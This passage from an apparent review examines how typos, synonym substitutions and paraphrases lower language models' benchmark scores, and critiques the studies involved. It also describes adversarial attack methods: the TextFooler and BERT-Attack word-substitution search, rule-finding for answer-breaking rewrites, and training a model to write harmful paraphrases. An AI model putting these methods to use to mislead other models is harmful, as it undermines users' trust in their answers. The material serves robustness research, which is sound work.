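- Yu and colleagues protected numbers, the markers that structure a task, and the target words in questions about word meaning. They also excluded typos on a list of those that form another real word.
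- Two language models screened every changed question, and three people with good French checked a sample of about 5% and the doubtful cases. They had to replace only four items out of 4,200.
- Several of the French tasks, such as guessing the rating from a product review, spread the evidence over many words. An MMLU question is often a single sentence that turns on one technical term.
- In the French study the models did not write anything. The researchers compared the probabilities of the possible answers, so a typo could not lead a model astray in the middle of a calculation.

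Protecting numbers and key words from typos is probably the most important of these. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) supports this. That earlier study also kept typos out of numbers and found small losses in French, where a 10% typo rate lowered the scores of three model families by 1.5 to 2.9 points, averaged over its tasks.

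The MMLU result is also odd because most of the loss comes at the lowest typo rate. GPT-4o mini lost 7 points when the rate rose from 0 to 5%, and only 6 more when it rose from 5% to 75%. In the other studies the loss grows much more evenly. Rounding could explain the difference. In an eight-word question, 5% is less than one word, so if a program puts at least one typo into every question, the real rate in short questions is well above the nominal one. Yu and colleagues round up or down at random, which keeps the average rate right, and Zhao and colleagues round to the nearest whole number, which leaves very short texts without typos. Whatever the cause, a 5% rate need not mean the same thing in every study, and the 7-point loss is a poor guide to how much a typo generally lowers a score.

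### Model size, language and human-like typos

Zhao and colleagues wrote a program to make typos that resemble people's own. It uses the keyboard layout of each of 12 languages and picks longer words more often. It swaps two letters only when they are typed with different hands, because such swaps happen when one hand gets ahead of the other. Readers of English judged 10 out of 15 of its sentences natural, against about 5 for a program that made the same four types of error without regard to the keyboard. The realistic typos also did less harm in most comparisons. At a typo rate of 10%, Gemma-3-4B solved 53.8% of the mathematics problems with realistic typos and 46.9% with the cruder ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model's training text contained typos like people's. If so, tests with random typos overstate how much ordinary users' typos harm the answers.

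One study tested 18 open models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, on language inference, multiple-choice questions, mathematics and translation. Typos lowered scores most in mathematics. They had little effect on language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, at a typo rate of 10%. Training a model to follow instructions raised its scores on clean text but did not make it more robust to typos, and neither did adding worked examples to the prompt.

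Whether larger models handle typos better depends on how the loss is measured. At a 10% typo rate, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its clean score, the middle one 5.7% and the largest 3.7%. In points, the smallest and largest lost almost the same amount, 2.4 and 2.3, because their clean scores were about 24 and 61. In the Qwen family, the relative losses were 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7% in the same order, so they did not shrink with size. A model that gets most questions wrong has few right answers to lose, so comparing losses in points makes small models look better, while the relative loss shows what share of its clean score a model loses.

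Other studies suggest that larger models do handle typos better. In the French tests, the loss fell from 1.8 points to 0.7 as Qwen3 grew from 8 to 32 billion parameters, and from 1.3 to 0.6 as Gemma-3 grew from 4 to 27 billion. On GSM8K, Llama-3.3-70B lost almost no points to keyboard noise (see the table above), while a related model with 8 billion parameters lost 18.

Language made at least as much difference as model size. At a typo rate of 10%, the Gemma models lost nothing in English, 2.8% of their score in French, 10.6% in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian. Russian is not short of training text, so scarcity alone cannot explain its large loss. The pattern also differed between model families. Qwen lost only 4.7% in Russian but 17.5% in Bengali, while OLMo, whose training text is mostly English, lost 15.8% in Russian but 5.9% in Bengali, where it had scored only about 20 on clean text. Most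 typo tests use English, which had the smallest relative loss of eight languages in the Gemma and OLMo families but the fifth smallest in Qwen. Depending on the model, these tests may therefore underestimate how much typos lower scores in some other languages.

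## What happens when words are replaced by synonyms?

Synonyms are correctly spelled and have usually appeared many times in the model's training data, so when one changes an answer, the cause is rarely that the word was split into unfamiliar tokens. Finding true synonyms is the harder problem, because a program that makes thousands of substitutions has to check whether each new word fits.

### Four ways to choose a substitute

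Testers have taken substitutes from four sources, each of which leads to its own kind of mistake. The table shows an example of each kind in the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight". The examples for word vectors and BERT come from *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022), and the other two are invented.

| Source | How it supplies substitutes | A mistake |
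|---|---|---|
| WordNet | A dictionary lists synonyms for every sense of the word | "Launch Escort" for "Launch Date" |
| Word vectors | The program takes the words with the nearest vectors | "Privy Remit" for "Private Team" |
| Masked language model | BERT predicts which words could stand in that position | "Public Team" for "Private Team" |
| Large language model | A prompt asks for synonyms that keep the meaning | "Private Crew" for "Private Team" |

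WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but many programs combine the lists. "Recommend" can mean to express a good opinion of something, with the synonym "commend", or to push for something, with the synonyms "urge" and "advocate". A program that combines these lists may turn "I highly recommend it" into "I highly urge it". Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 news items that a WordNet-based attack had altered. The attack had replaced 26,600 words, 20% of them with a synonym for the sense used in the sentence and 75% with a synonym for a different sense. These percentages are approximate because a program was used to identify the sense of each word.

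Word vectors are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Opposites such as "cheap" and "expensive" also have similar uses, so attackers often take vectors from a procedure called counter-fitting, which moves synonyms closer together and opposites further apart. But each word has only one vector for all its senses. The neighbours of "private" include "soldier" and "secret", and those of "team" include "computer". Wu and colleagues made this kind of mistake when they replaced "forces" with "troops" in a physics passage.

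A masked language model such as BERT is trained to predict hidden words from their context. If the tester hides "private" in the headline, BERT's suggestions include "ukrainian" and "facebook", which are unrelated to who owns the team. Leaving the word visible produces closer suggestions, such as "personal" and "independent", but also "public", which means the opposite.

Chiang and Lee counted how many of the top 30 candidates were synonyms in the right sense. The average was 0.22 for word vectors, 0.08 for BERT with the word hidden and 0.14 with the word visible. This count is too strict, since a word can fit a sentence without being a synonym in WordNet. For example, BERT's candidates for "sets" include "announces", which would work in the headline. Nobody judged the candidates that WordNet did not list, but most of the printed candidates are clearly unusable.

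A large language model reads the whole sentence and can usually tell which sense of a word is meant. Its mistakes are harder to notice because they read well. In the headline, replacing "team" with "crew" would change the meaning from the group that built the rocket to the people who fly it.

### TextFooler and BERT-Attack

The best-known attacks on BERT combine these sources of synonyms with an adversarial search. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which finds synonyms using word vectors. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) used one copy of BERT to find substitutes that mislead another. Both programs need only the attacked model's outputs and follow the same four steps.

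1. **Rank the words.** The program removes or masks each word in turn and measures how far the model's score for the correct label falls. If $F_y(X)$ is that score for the text $X$, and $X_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word $i$, the importance of the word is
$$I_i = F_y(X) - F_y(X_{\setminus i}).$$
(TextFooler adds a second term if the removal already changes the label.) The attack starts with the most important word.
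2. **Propose substitutes.** TextFooler takes up to 50 words with nearby vectors. BERT-Attack takes the words that BERT finds most probable in that position, with the original word left visible.
3. **Filter them.** TextFooler keeps only words of the same part of speech. BERT-Attack removes function words and, in sentiment tasks, opposites. Both also require a minimum similarity between the old and new texts, measured by a sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a vector.
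4. **Query the model.** The program tries the remaining candidates on the model. If one changes the label, the attack has succeeded. If none does, the program keeps the candidate that most lowers the score for the correct label, and returns to step 2 with the next word.

The table shows BERT's accuracy before and after both attacks, with the share of words changed in brackets. In the inference task, the model judges whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The attacks changed the second sentence.

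| Task | Before | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.9% | 13.6% (6.1%) | 11.4% (4.4%) |
| News topics (AG News) | 94.2% | 12.5% (22.0%) | 10.6% (15.4%) |
| Inference (SNLI) | 89.4% | 4.0% (18.5%) | 7.4% (12.4%) |

Both papers tested classification and natural language inference, not question answering, so their figures do not show how often synonyms would turn a question-answering model's correct answers into wrong ones.

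Most of the damage comes from the search for harmful changes. When Jin and colleagues skipped ranking the words by importance and changed the same number of words at random positions, BERT's accuracy was 80.8% on news topics instead of 12.5%, and 59.2% on inference instead of 4.0%. This version still tried many substitutes for each word and kept the most harmful, so randomly chosen synonyms would probably do less harm.

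Some substitutions also changed the meaning of the text. Human judges gave the original and the altered text the same label in 92% of TextFooler's film reviews and 85% of its inference pairs. For BERT-Attack, human accuracy on another inference set, MNLI, fell from 90% to 70%. BERT's accuracy there fell to between 7% and 14%, so unclear texts explain only part of its loss. In one example from Li and colleagues, "Some rooms have balconies" becomes "Many rooms have balconies". It is paired with the claim that all the rooms have balconies, and the reference label is "contradiction". BERT switched to "neutral", which counts as an error. Strictly speaking, though, neither "some" nor "many" rules out "all", so the new answer is arguably better than the reference.

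The filters are also weak. Chiang and Lee found that a sentence encoder gave about the same similarity to the original text whether words were replaced by opposites or by synonyms. A later version of TextFooler set stricter limits and added a grammar checker, but in attacks on a BERT news classifier, 43% of its replacements were other forms of the same word, such as "Voted" for "Vote". Such forms have very similar vectors, and the checker missed most wrong verb forms.

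This sloppiness may matter less for classification than it seems. TextFooler turned a "manned rocket" into a "desolate bomb" in the story under the spaceflight headline, but a reader could still guess that the story was about space. Replacing a word in a question is riskier, because the answer may depend on that word.

### Random synonyms in word problems

Random synonyms can lower scores even without a search for ones that cause errors. In *Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust*, Zheng and Saparov (2023) gave every noun and verb in a problem a 20% chance of being replaced by a WordNet synonym. The score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the GSM8K maths problems fell by 10 to 12 points, depending on the prompt. Swapping letters in about 10% of the words lowered its score by only 3 to 4 points.

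Zheng and Saparov suggest that the substitutions create correct but rare phrases, such as "She eats three repasts per day". That sentence keeps its meaning, so a wrong answer there would be the model's error. In another of their examples, Elsa has 5 cars, Anna has 2 more vehicles than Elsa, and the question is how many automobiles they have together. The original used "cars" all three times. With the new wording, Elsa might also own a motorcycle, so a strict reader could no longer work out the total. Since the program also ignored word senses, the loss of 10 to 12 points must include some problems that no longer had the same answer.

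### Synonyms and syntax compared in 23 models

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) compared synonym replacement with changes of syntax on a much larger scale. It tested 23 models, from about 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, on three benchmarks: nearly all of MMLU (15,858 questions), 1,000 sampled SQuAD questions, and AMEGA, a set of 20 diagnostic cases written by physicians. A language model marks the answers to AMEGA's 135 open questions against 1,337 criteria from clinical guidelines, with up to 50 points per case. The models received no worked examples and used deterministic decoding.

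For the synonym test, Llama-3.3-70B rewrote each item under instructions to replace words with suitable synonyms but keep the meaning and the field's technical terms. For SQuAD, it also had to leave the answer in the passage unchanged.

The syntax test had two stages. A parser first found the subject, object and other parts of each sentence's main clause, and rules determined which of eight changes were possible. These were four pairs of opposite operations:

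- Active to passive, and back.
- "That she left is odd" to "It is odd that she left", and back.
- Moving a question word to the front of the sentence, and back.
- "Gave him the book" to "gave the book to him", and back.

If several changes were possible, the program chose one at random. The same Llama model then made the change, with instructions to preserve the content. For example, it changed "Which of the following approaches expresses this?" to "This is expressed by which of the following approaches?"

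The table gives the average losses over all 23 models. For SQuAD, the study uses EM, F1 and a similarity score that gives partial credit to answers that express the right meaning in different words. The averages for EM and similarity are calculated from the study's results for individual models.

| Benchmark | Loss from synonyms | Loss from syntax |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD, EM | 4.2 | 2.7 |
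| SQuAD, F1 | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| SQuAD, similarity | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| AMEGA, points out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that language models depend more on surface wording than on grammatical structure. The large gap on MMLU seems to support this, but on SQuAD the gap is under one point of F1 and nearly zero in the similarity score. On AMEGA, synonyms caused a statistically significant loss in only 9 of the 23 models, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim of significant losses across nearly all models and tasks.

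### Were the substitutes still synonyms?

An MMLU example in the study shows a serious flaw in the synonym test. The question is which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives are more imperative to survival than others. The table shows what the synonym replacement did to the four answer options.

| Original option | After the synonym test |
|---|---|
| Homeostatic regulation | Equilibrium regulation |
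| Goal-setting | Objective-establishing |
| Expectancy-value | Anticipation-benefit |
| Hierarchy of needs (correct) | Ladder of necessities |

Llama replaced "hierarchy of needs", the established name of Maslow's theory, with "ladder of necessities". It also replaced the other three options, which were established psychology terms too, despite the instruction to keep technical terms. A student who knew the theory could probably still pick the right option, because a ladder suggests a ranking. But many MMLU questions test only knowledge of the correct term, and a poor synonym can make such a question unanswerable.

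This flaw also undermines the comparison with syntax. In the printed example, the syntax test didn't change the answer options, so on MMLU the study compares changes to both question and options with changes to the question only. The synonym test could also replace many words in a sentence, whereas the syntax test made one change to the main clause, or none if none of its eight changes applied. On SQuAD, where the researchers protected the answer, synonyms did much less harm than on MMLU and only slightly more than syntax. The tasks differ in other ways, but this is what one would expect if the damaged options caused much of the MMLU loss.

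A rough calculation shows how much damage that explanation would require. Qwen3-235B, one of the best models in the study, scored 85.5% on MMLU and lost 9.4 points. Suppose that a share $u$ of the questions became unanswerable, that the model guessed among the four options on those, and that nothing else changed. If the damaged questions were of average difficulty, its loss would be

$$u\,(0.855 - 0.25) = 0.094,$$

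which gives $u \approx 0.16$. If about one question in six had lost its meaning, this would explain the entire drop. That is not an extravagant figure, given that about a quarter of the word-level changes failed Tran's check of meaning. The paper reports no human check of the rewritten questions, so the true share is unknown.

The 18 models that originally scored above 60% also had similar losses, between 7.6 and 10.2 points, although they came from several companies and differed widely in size. Damaged questions would affect all these models similarly, but so would a shared dependence on familiar wording or having memorized the original questions during training. Running the models on the reworded questions with the original answer options would help to separate these explanations, as would giving the reworded version to people who know the subject.

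### Did the rankings change?

Kostić and colleagues also conclude that small changes of wording make leaderboards unreliable. They compared each benchmark's ranking of the models before and after the changes using Kendall's $\tau$. Ignoring ties, if $C$ pairs of models keep their order and $D$ pairs swap, then

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

A value of 1 means that no pair swapped. The brackets give the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

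| Change | MMLU | SQuAD | AMEGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.98 (0.93) | 0.93 (0.83) | 0.89 (0.80) |
| Syntax | 0.99 (0.97) | 0.87 (0.75) | 0.87 (0.75) |

Twenty-three models form 253 pairs. A $\tau$ of 0.98 means that only two or three pairs changed order, and 0.87 means that about 16 did. The MMLU ranking therefore hardly changed, although scores fell most on that benchmark. On SQuAD and AMEGA, changing the syntax altered the rankings at least as much as substituting synonyms, even though it lowered scores less. This does not fit the claim that models are mainly sensitive to words.

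Most of the changes in rank on SQuAD were among models whose original scores were almost equal. GPT-4.1-Nano fell from 8th to 12th place with synonyms, but the original similarity scores of the models in 8th to 14th place were within 0.7 points of one another. The same six models stayed in the top six places under both kinds of change. A half-point difference is not a reliable basis for choosing between two models, even without synonyms, but the rankings give little reason to doubt larger differences.

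### Are larger models more fragile?

The study also concludes that larger models are not reliably more robust. On MMLU, larger models lost more, with a correlation between the loss and the logarithm of the number of parameters of 0.84 for synonyms and 0.72 for syntax. Larger models lost less on SQuAD, where the correlations were −0.47 for synonyms and −0.79 for syntax, and on AMEGA, where the correlation for synonyms was −0.67.

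The MMLU result is largely an effect of measuring losses in points, which makes weak models look more robust, as in the typo tests. A model that guesses among four options gets 25% right, and rewording cannot lower that. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7% and lost 0.9 points, which hardly makes it robust. To correct for guessing, suppose that a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then

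$$A_0 = k + \frac{1-k}{4}.$$

If rewording destroys a share $d$ of the known answers, and the model guesses on those as well, it loses three quarters of $kd$. Since $\tfrac{3}{4}k = A_0 - \tfrac{1}{4}$, this gives

$$d = \frac{A_0 - A_1}{A_0 - 0.25}.$$

The table applies this formula to the study's results for synonyms.

| Model | Accuracy before | Loss in points | Share of known answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
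| Gemma-3-1B | 38.8% | 2.7 | 20% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.5% | 9.5 | 18% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.0% | 7.0 | 21% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.4% | 9.3 | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.5% | 9.4 | 16% |

Gemma's loss in percentage points more than tripled with model size, but the share of known answers that it lost fell slightly. Model size is public for 17 of the 23 models. Excluding the two that scored at or below chance, the correlation between size and the share lost is about −0.74, so larger models appear somewhat more robust. The correction for guessing is crude, since models can often rule out one or two options. The smallest Gemma model also scored only 13.3%, well below chance, so it was not simply guessing among the options. But the uncorrected figures are not evidence that scale makes models fragile.

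The SQuAD result is more convincing because this distortion would make Gemma-3-270M's drop look smaller. The model's F1 started at only 36.0, which left little room to fall, yet syntax changes lowered it by 5.8 points, more than for any other model.

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) also links ability with stability. The researchers tested nine open models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, including MMLU. Each example came in 24 versions, with changes such as paraphrased prompts, different worked examples, random strings and different levels of randomness in the output. The researchers measured consistency as the share of examples on which a model gave the same answer in all 24 versions, right or wrong. A model's accuracy on a dataset explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. Some link is inevitable, because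 a model that is nearly always right must nearly always give the same answer. But on the IMDB film reviews, the models were consistent on 81 to 94% of examples, compared with the 33 to 54% expected if errors had occurred independently in each version.

The 24 versions mixed many kinds of change, so the result is not specific to synonyms. Models of similar accuracy can also differ in consistency. OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy on BoolQ, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%. In the synonym test on MMLU, the same two models lost 9.7 and 9.6 points. The average loss under a single rewording can therefore fail to show differences in consistency that appear over many versions.

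## What happens when the question is rephrased or its grammar is changed?

A paraphrase can change a question's words, their order and its grammar at once. People paraphrase when they repeat a question, so paraphrases are a more natural test than swapped synonyms. But paraphrases are harder to produce in large numbers and to check, and the results depend heavily on who or what wrote them.

### Paraphrases by way of Portuguese and French

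Back-translation, which means translating a sentence into another language and back, often changes its wording. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, used it to find rewordings that change a model's answer. They trained programs to translate between English and Portuguese and between English and French. For a question $x$, these programs give each possible rewording $x'$ a probability $P(x'\mid x)$ of being the back-translated result. Rewordings that sound unnatural or lose the question's meaning tend to get a low probability.

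These probabilities are not comparable between questions. If a question has ten good paraphrases, they share the probability between them, while a single good paraphrase would get most of it. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore compared each rewording with the probability that the original question comes back unchanged:

$$S(x,x') = \min\left(1, \frac{P(x'\mid x)}{P(x\mid x)}\right).$$

A rewording counts as equivalent if $S$ reaches a threshold. The researchers asked crowdworkers to judge sample pairs and chose the threshold that best separated the equivalent pairs from the others, which was 0.0008. A rewording could therefore pass even if it was a thousand times less probable than the original.

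In this adversarial search, the program then tries the paraphrases on the model, starting with the highest-scoring one, until the answer changes or the scores fall below the threshold. In one example, a model that answers questions about pictures answered "pink" to "What color is the tray?" but "green" to "What colour is the tray?" and "Which color is the tray?"

Such a search often succeeds. Ribeiro and colleagues took 100 questions that the picture model had answered correctly and gave each to three crowdworkers, who had ten attempts to change the model's answer without changing the question's meaning. A separate group of judges found that they succeeded in 34% of cases. The program's top-ranked paraphrase succeeded in 36%, and the best of its top five, as chosen by crowdworkers, in 45%.

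### From single cases to general rules

A single changed answer may be a fluke, so the researchers looked for rules that change many answers. Their program does this in four steps:

1. It finds the shortest stretch of words that differs between a question and its harmful paraphrase. "What color is it?" and "Which color is it?" give the rule "What" → "Which".
2. It adds narrower versions of the rule, with neighbouring words ("What color" → "Which color") or with parts of speech ("What NOUN" → "Which NOUN").
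3. It discards rules that keep the meaning in fewer than 90% of cases. "What" → "Which" fails here, because it also produces "Which is he doing?"
4. It picks a small set of rules that together break as many answers as possible, each time adding the rule that contributes most beyond those already chosen.

A person then decides which of the chosen rules describe real faults. The table shows how some of these rules affected the SQuAD answers of BiDAF, the older reading model from the typo tests.

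| Rule | Example of a changed question | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "What" + verb → "What's" | What's the NASUWT? | 2% |
| "What" + noun → "Which" + noun | Which resource was mined in the Newcastle area? | 1% |
| "What" + verb → "So what" + verb | So what is a new trend in teaching? | 2% |
| "What" + past-tense verb → "And what" + verb | And what did Tesla develop in 1887? | 2% |
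| "?" → "??" | How long is the Rhine?? | 3% |

The percentages are shares of all the questions BiDAF had answered correctly, including those a rule did not change. Nearly every question ends in a question mark, so 3% is close to the real failure rate when the question mark is doubled. Only some questions begin with "What" and a noun, so the failure rate among those must be higher than 1%. The figures also leave out wrong answers that a rule turned into right ones.

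The new answers vary in how wrong they are. When a question about the length of the Rhine had two question marks, the answer changed from "1,230 km" to "more than 1,050,000". But when "What has been the result of this publicity?" became "What's been the result", BiDAF merely shortened its answer from "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct" to "teacher misconduct".

The picture model was more fragile. Changing "What" to "Which" before a noun made 3.9% of its right answers wrong, probably because its training questions all began with "What", "Where", "When", "Who", "Why" or "How", and never with "Which". Four rules together made more than 10% wrong. The rules do need the final human check, because experts judged that, on average, fewer than 9 of the 20 rules proposed for the picture model kept the question's meaning.

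### Plain paraphrases and misleading ones

Rules found by searching for a model's errors do not measure how well it handles ordinary rewording. To measure this, Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, built a test set without using any of the models under test. They trained a network to rewrite a question using a suggested word or phrase, and took the suggestions from a large paraphrase database. For example, in a question about measures that the European Court of Justice cannot uphold, the network changed "incompatible with what?" to "inconsistent with what?"

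An automatic check removed all but the closest paraphrases, but human raters accepted only 78% of those that remained as having the same meaning. Gan and Ng kept a paraphrase only if both of its raters accepted it, and used at most one per original question. This left 1,062 paraphrased SQuAD questions.

Gan and Ng wrote a second set of 56 questions by hand to exploit a known weakness of reading models, which tend to take answers from text that shares words with the question and contains the right type of answer. They found passages that contained a plausible wrong answer and reworded the question using words near that answer. For example, one passage states that episodes of *Doctor Who* "have been televised since 1963" and that the series was filmed for HDTV from 2009. The model answered 2009 when asked "In what year did Doctor Who begin being shown in HDTV?" but 1963 when asked "Since what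 year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?"

The table gives F1 for BERT, BiDAF and DrQA, another older reading model.

| Model | Plain set, original | Plain set, paraphrased | Misleading set, original | Misleading set, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.78 | 87.63 | 89.31 | 63.18 |
| DrQA | 76.25 | 74.25 | 81.02 | 48.94 |
| BiDAF | 76.85 | 73.51 | 81.55 | 38.30 |

On the plain set, the models' scores fell by only 2 to 3 points. BERT's exact match fell from 83.6% to 79.8%, a net loss of 40 correct answers. F1 fell nearly as far as exact match, so most of the new errors must have been different answers rather than answers with a word too many or too few. BERT lost more than DrQA, although it scored much higher on the original questions.

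On the misleading set, BERT's exact matches fell from 46 to 32 of the 56 questions, DrQA's from 40 to 22, and BiDAF's from 42 to 17. The set is small, and Gan and Ng report no independent check of its wording, but these drops are far too large to be due to chance. They apply only to questions whose passage contains a tempting wrong answer.

The two sets also show that oversensitivity and overstability can have the same cause. A model that changes its answer to the *Doctor Who* question is oversensitive, because the meaning of the question has not changed. It makes this mistake by matching "televised" and "since" in the passage, and the same shortcut would lead it to accept a sentence about umbrella prices as an answer about rain, which is overstability.

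### A test on school science questions

Language models with far more training than BERT also lose accuracy when someone rephrases a question. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, on ARC, a multiple-choice benchmark of school science questions with an easy and a hard part. Each model answered questions that the other had paraphrased. The answer options stayed the same, and the models answered without randomness.

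| Answering model | Part of ARC | Original | Paraphrased | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Easy | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hard | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Mistral-7B | Easy | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Mistral-7B | Hard | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.06 |

Qwen's drop on the hard part is 0.07 rather than 0.06, presumably because of rounding. Each row covers about 300 questions, so a drop of 0.06 is a net loss of about 18 correct answers. Some wrong answers also became right.

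Part of the drop probably comes from bad paraphrases. The automatic checks required only that a paraphrase differ from the original and be at least 60% as long. None tested its meaning, and when Navarro Carranza read a sample, he found paraphrases that had added or lost information. But the program used the original question whenever no paraphrase passed the checks, which makes the drop look smaller.

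The design also cannot show which model is more robust. Mistral had the largest drop, but it answered paraphrases written by Qwen, while Qwen answered paraphrases written by Mistral. The drop could therefore come from either Mistral's answers or Qwen's paraphrases. Testing the models on the same checked paraphrases would settle this.

Changing only a question's grammar seems to do less harm than paraphrasing it freely. When Kostić and colleagues changed only the syntax of MMLU questions, the 23 models they tested lost 1.6 points on average. A free paraphrase also changes words, and it gives the paraphrasing model more chances to change the meaning.

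### Do the same questions keep failing?

*Hallucination-R1* gives failure rates for one paraphrase and for five, so it can show whether failures are concentrated on certain questions. The earlier example of partial overlap comes from its results for Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. The model answered 247 of the 790 questions correctly. A small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, paraphrased those 247, and a larger one, DeepSeek-V3, checked whether each paraphrase kept the meaning. A wrong answer counted as a failure only if the paraphrase passed.

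One paraphrase broke 34% of the right answers and at least one of five broke 74%, compared with about 87% if failures had been independent and equally likely for every question. To see why the rate is lower when some questions are more fragile than others, let $q_i$ be the chance that a random paraphrase breaks the answer to question $i$, and suppose that the five paraphrases of a question are independent draws. The expected failure rates are then

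$$F_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i, \qquad F_5 = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-q_i)^5.$$

If every $q_i$ were 0.34, only about $0.66^5 \times 247 \approx 31$ questions would have had no failures across all five paraphrases, but 65 had none. Variation between questions always lowers $F_5$ in this way, because failures are concentrated on some questions and $F_5$ counts each question only once, however many of its paraphrases fail. For example, both observed rates would fit a model that never failed on 22% of the questions and failed on the rest under 43% of paraphrases, though many other mixtures would fit as well.

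Some of this clustering may come from the paraphrases rather than from Llama. Five paraphrases of one question may resemble each other. Also, only 65% of Qwen2.5-3B's paraphrases passed DeepSeek-V3's check, and if DeepSeek-V3 rejected most paraphrases of a question, Llama had little chance to fail on it.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-3B to write more harmful paraphrases. The first stage of training rewarded paraphrases that kept the question's meaning but differed from one another. The second stage gave a higher reward when a paraphrase made another copy of Qwen2.5-3B answer wrongly. The trained model can write harmful paraphrases for other models without testing them first. The table shows the results on TruthfulQA, alongside the failure rate that five independent paraphrases would have produced.

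| Answering model | Failed under one | Failed under at least one of five | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 87% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 48% | 87% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 15% | 27% |

Each model's failures clustered on particular questions. The clustering was strongest in DeepSeek-V3, where a single paraphrase exposed three quarters of the questions that failed on at least one of five paraphrases. GPT-5 was far more robust than the other models, but one in seven of the questions it first answered correctly still failed at least once when paraphrased. That share was 26% on SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions.

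### Why these failure rates are so high

The 34% failure rate for one paraphrase is much larger than the drop of 6 to 10 points on ARC, mainly because the two studies count different things. *Hallucination-R1* starts from questions that the model answered correctly and counts only the answers that become wrong, whereas the ARC figures subtract the answers that become right. Some of the initially correct answers will also have been lucky guesses, and the model is unlikely to guess correctly again after rewording.

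In the same study, the gains from rephrasing could be large. Qwen3-8B answered questions from SimpleQuestions that DeepSeek-V3 had paraphrased in up to eight ways. It answered 21.6% of the paraphrases correctly, but it got 42.0% of the questions right in at least one wording and only 5.7% in all of them. So it answered only about one in seven of the questions it could get right in some wording correctly in every wording.

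The paraphrases were also unusual, in a style few people use to ask for a fact. The paraphrasing model was told to expose weaknesses, with suggestions to use double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language.

Errors in checking whether a paraphrase kept the question's meaning may matter too. In a sample of 100 questions, human judges accepted 83% of single paraphrases and three language models accepted 84 to 87%. These rates are similar, but the people and models may have accepted different paraphrases. A paraphrase that was accepted despite changing the meaning would be especially likely to produce an answer marked wrong, so such paraphrases would be more common among the failures than in the whole sample.

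The study credits its training method with making the paraphrases more harmful, but a comparison of different paraphrasing models suggests a more modest conclusion. The table shows how these models' paraphrases affected answers to the 323 TruthfulQA questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly. The last column divides the failure rate by the share of paraphrases that passed the check, which assumes that this share was the same for these 323 questions as for the whole set.

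| Paraphrasing model | Paraphrases that passed | Answers that failed | Failures per passed paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 65% | 30% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 87% | 46% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, untrained | 93% | 42% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3, untrained | 98% | 51% | 52% |

Training improved the paraphrases mostly by making them keep the meaning more often, and only slightly by making them more damaging. DeepSeek-V3's paraphrases did as much damage without special training. A tester with access to a strong language model therefore needs only a prompt to find wordings that make a small model answer incorrectly.

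### Answering from the sentence pattern

One possible cause of these failures is grammatical. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that models learn to associate a sequence of parts of speech with a subject area and then answer from that pattern. For example, "Where is Paris located?" and the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" both consist of an adverb, a verb, a name and a participle. A model that answers "France" to both may be responding to the pattern, or it may simply have memorised that Paris and France go together.

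To test whether models can learn such a link, Shaib and colleagues built training data in which they controlled it. They took pairs of names from a collection of Wikipedia facts, such as a place and its country or a work and its genre. The relations covered places, people, organisations and creative works. Each relation had its own sentence pattern, and the wording gave no hint of the relation. For example, one sentence for countries linked the first name to the second with the phrase "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". They trained OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 such examples.

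They then asked the models to complete the facts in five kinds of sentence: the training sentence, one with synonyms, one with antonyms, one with random words of the same parts of speech, and a paraphrase with a different structure. They tested each kind with the relation's own sentence pattern and with a pattern from another area, such as a country fact in the sentence used for genres. The table shows the share of correct completions for the model versions that were also trained to follow instructions.

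| Model and pattern | Training sentence | Synonyms | Antonyms | Random words | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, own pattern | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
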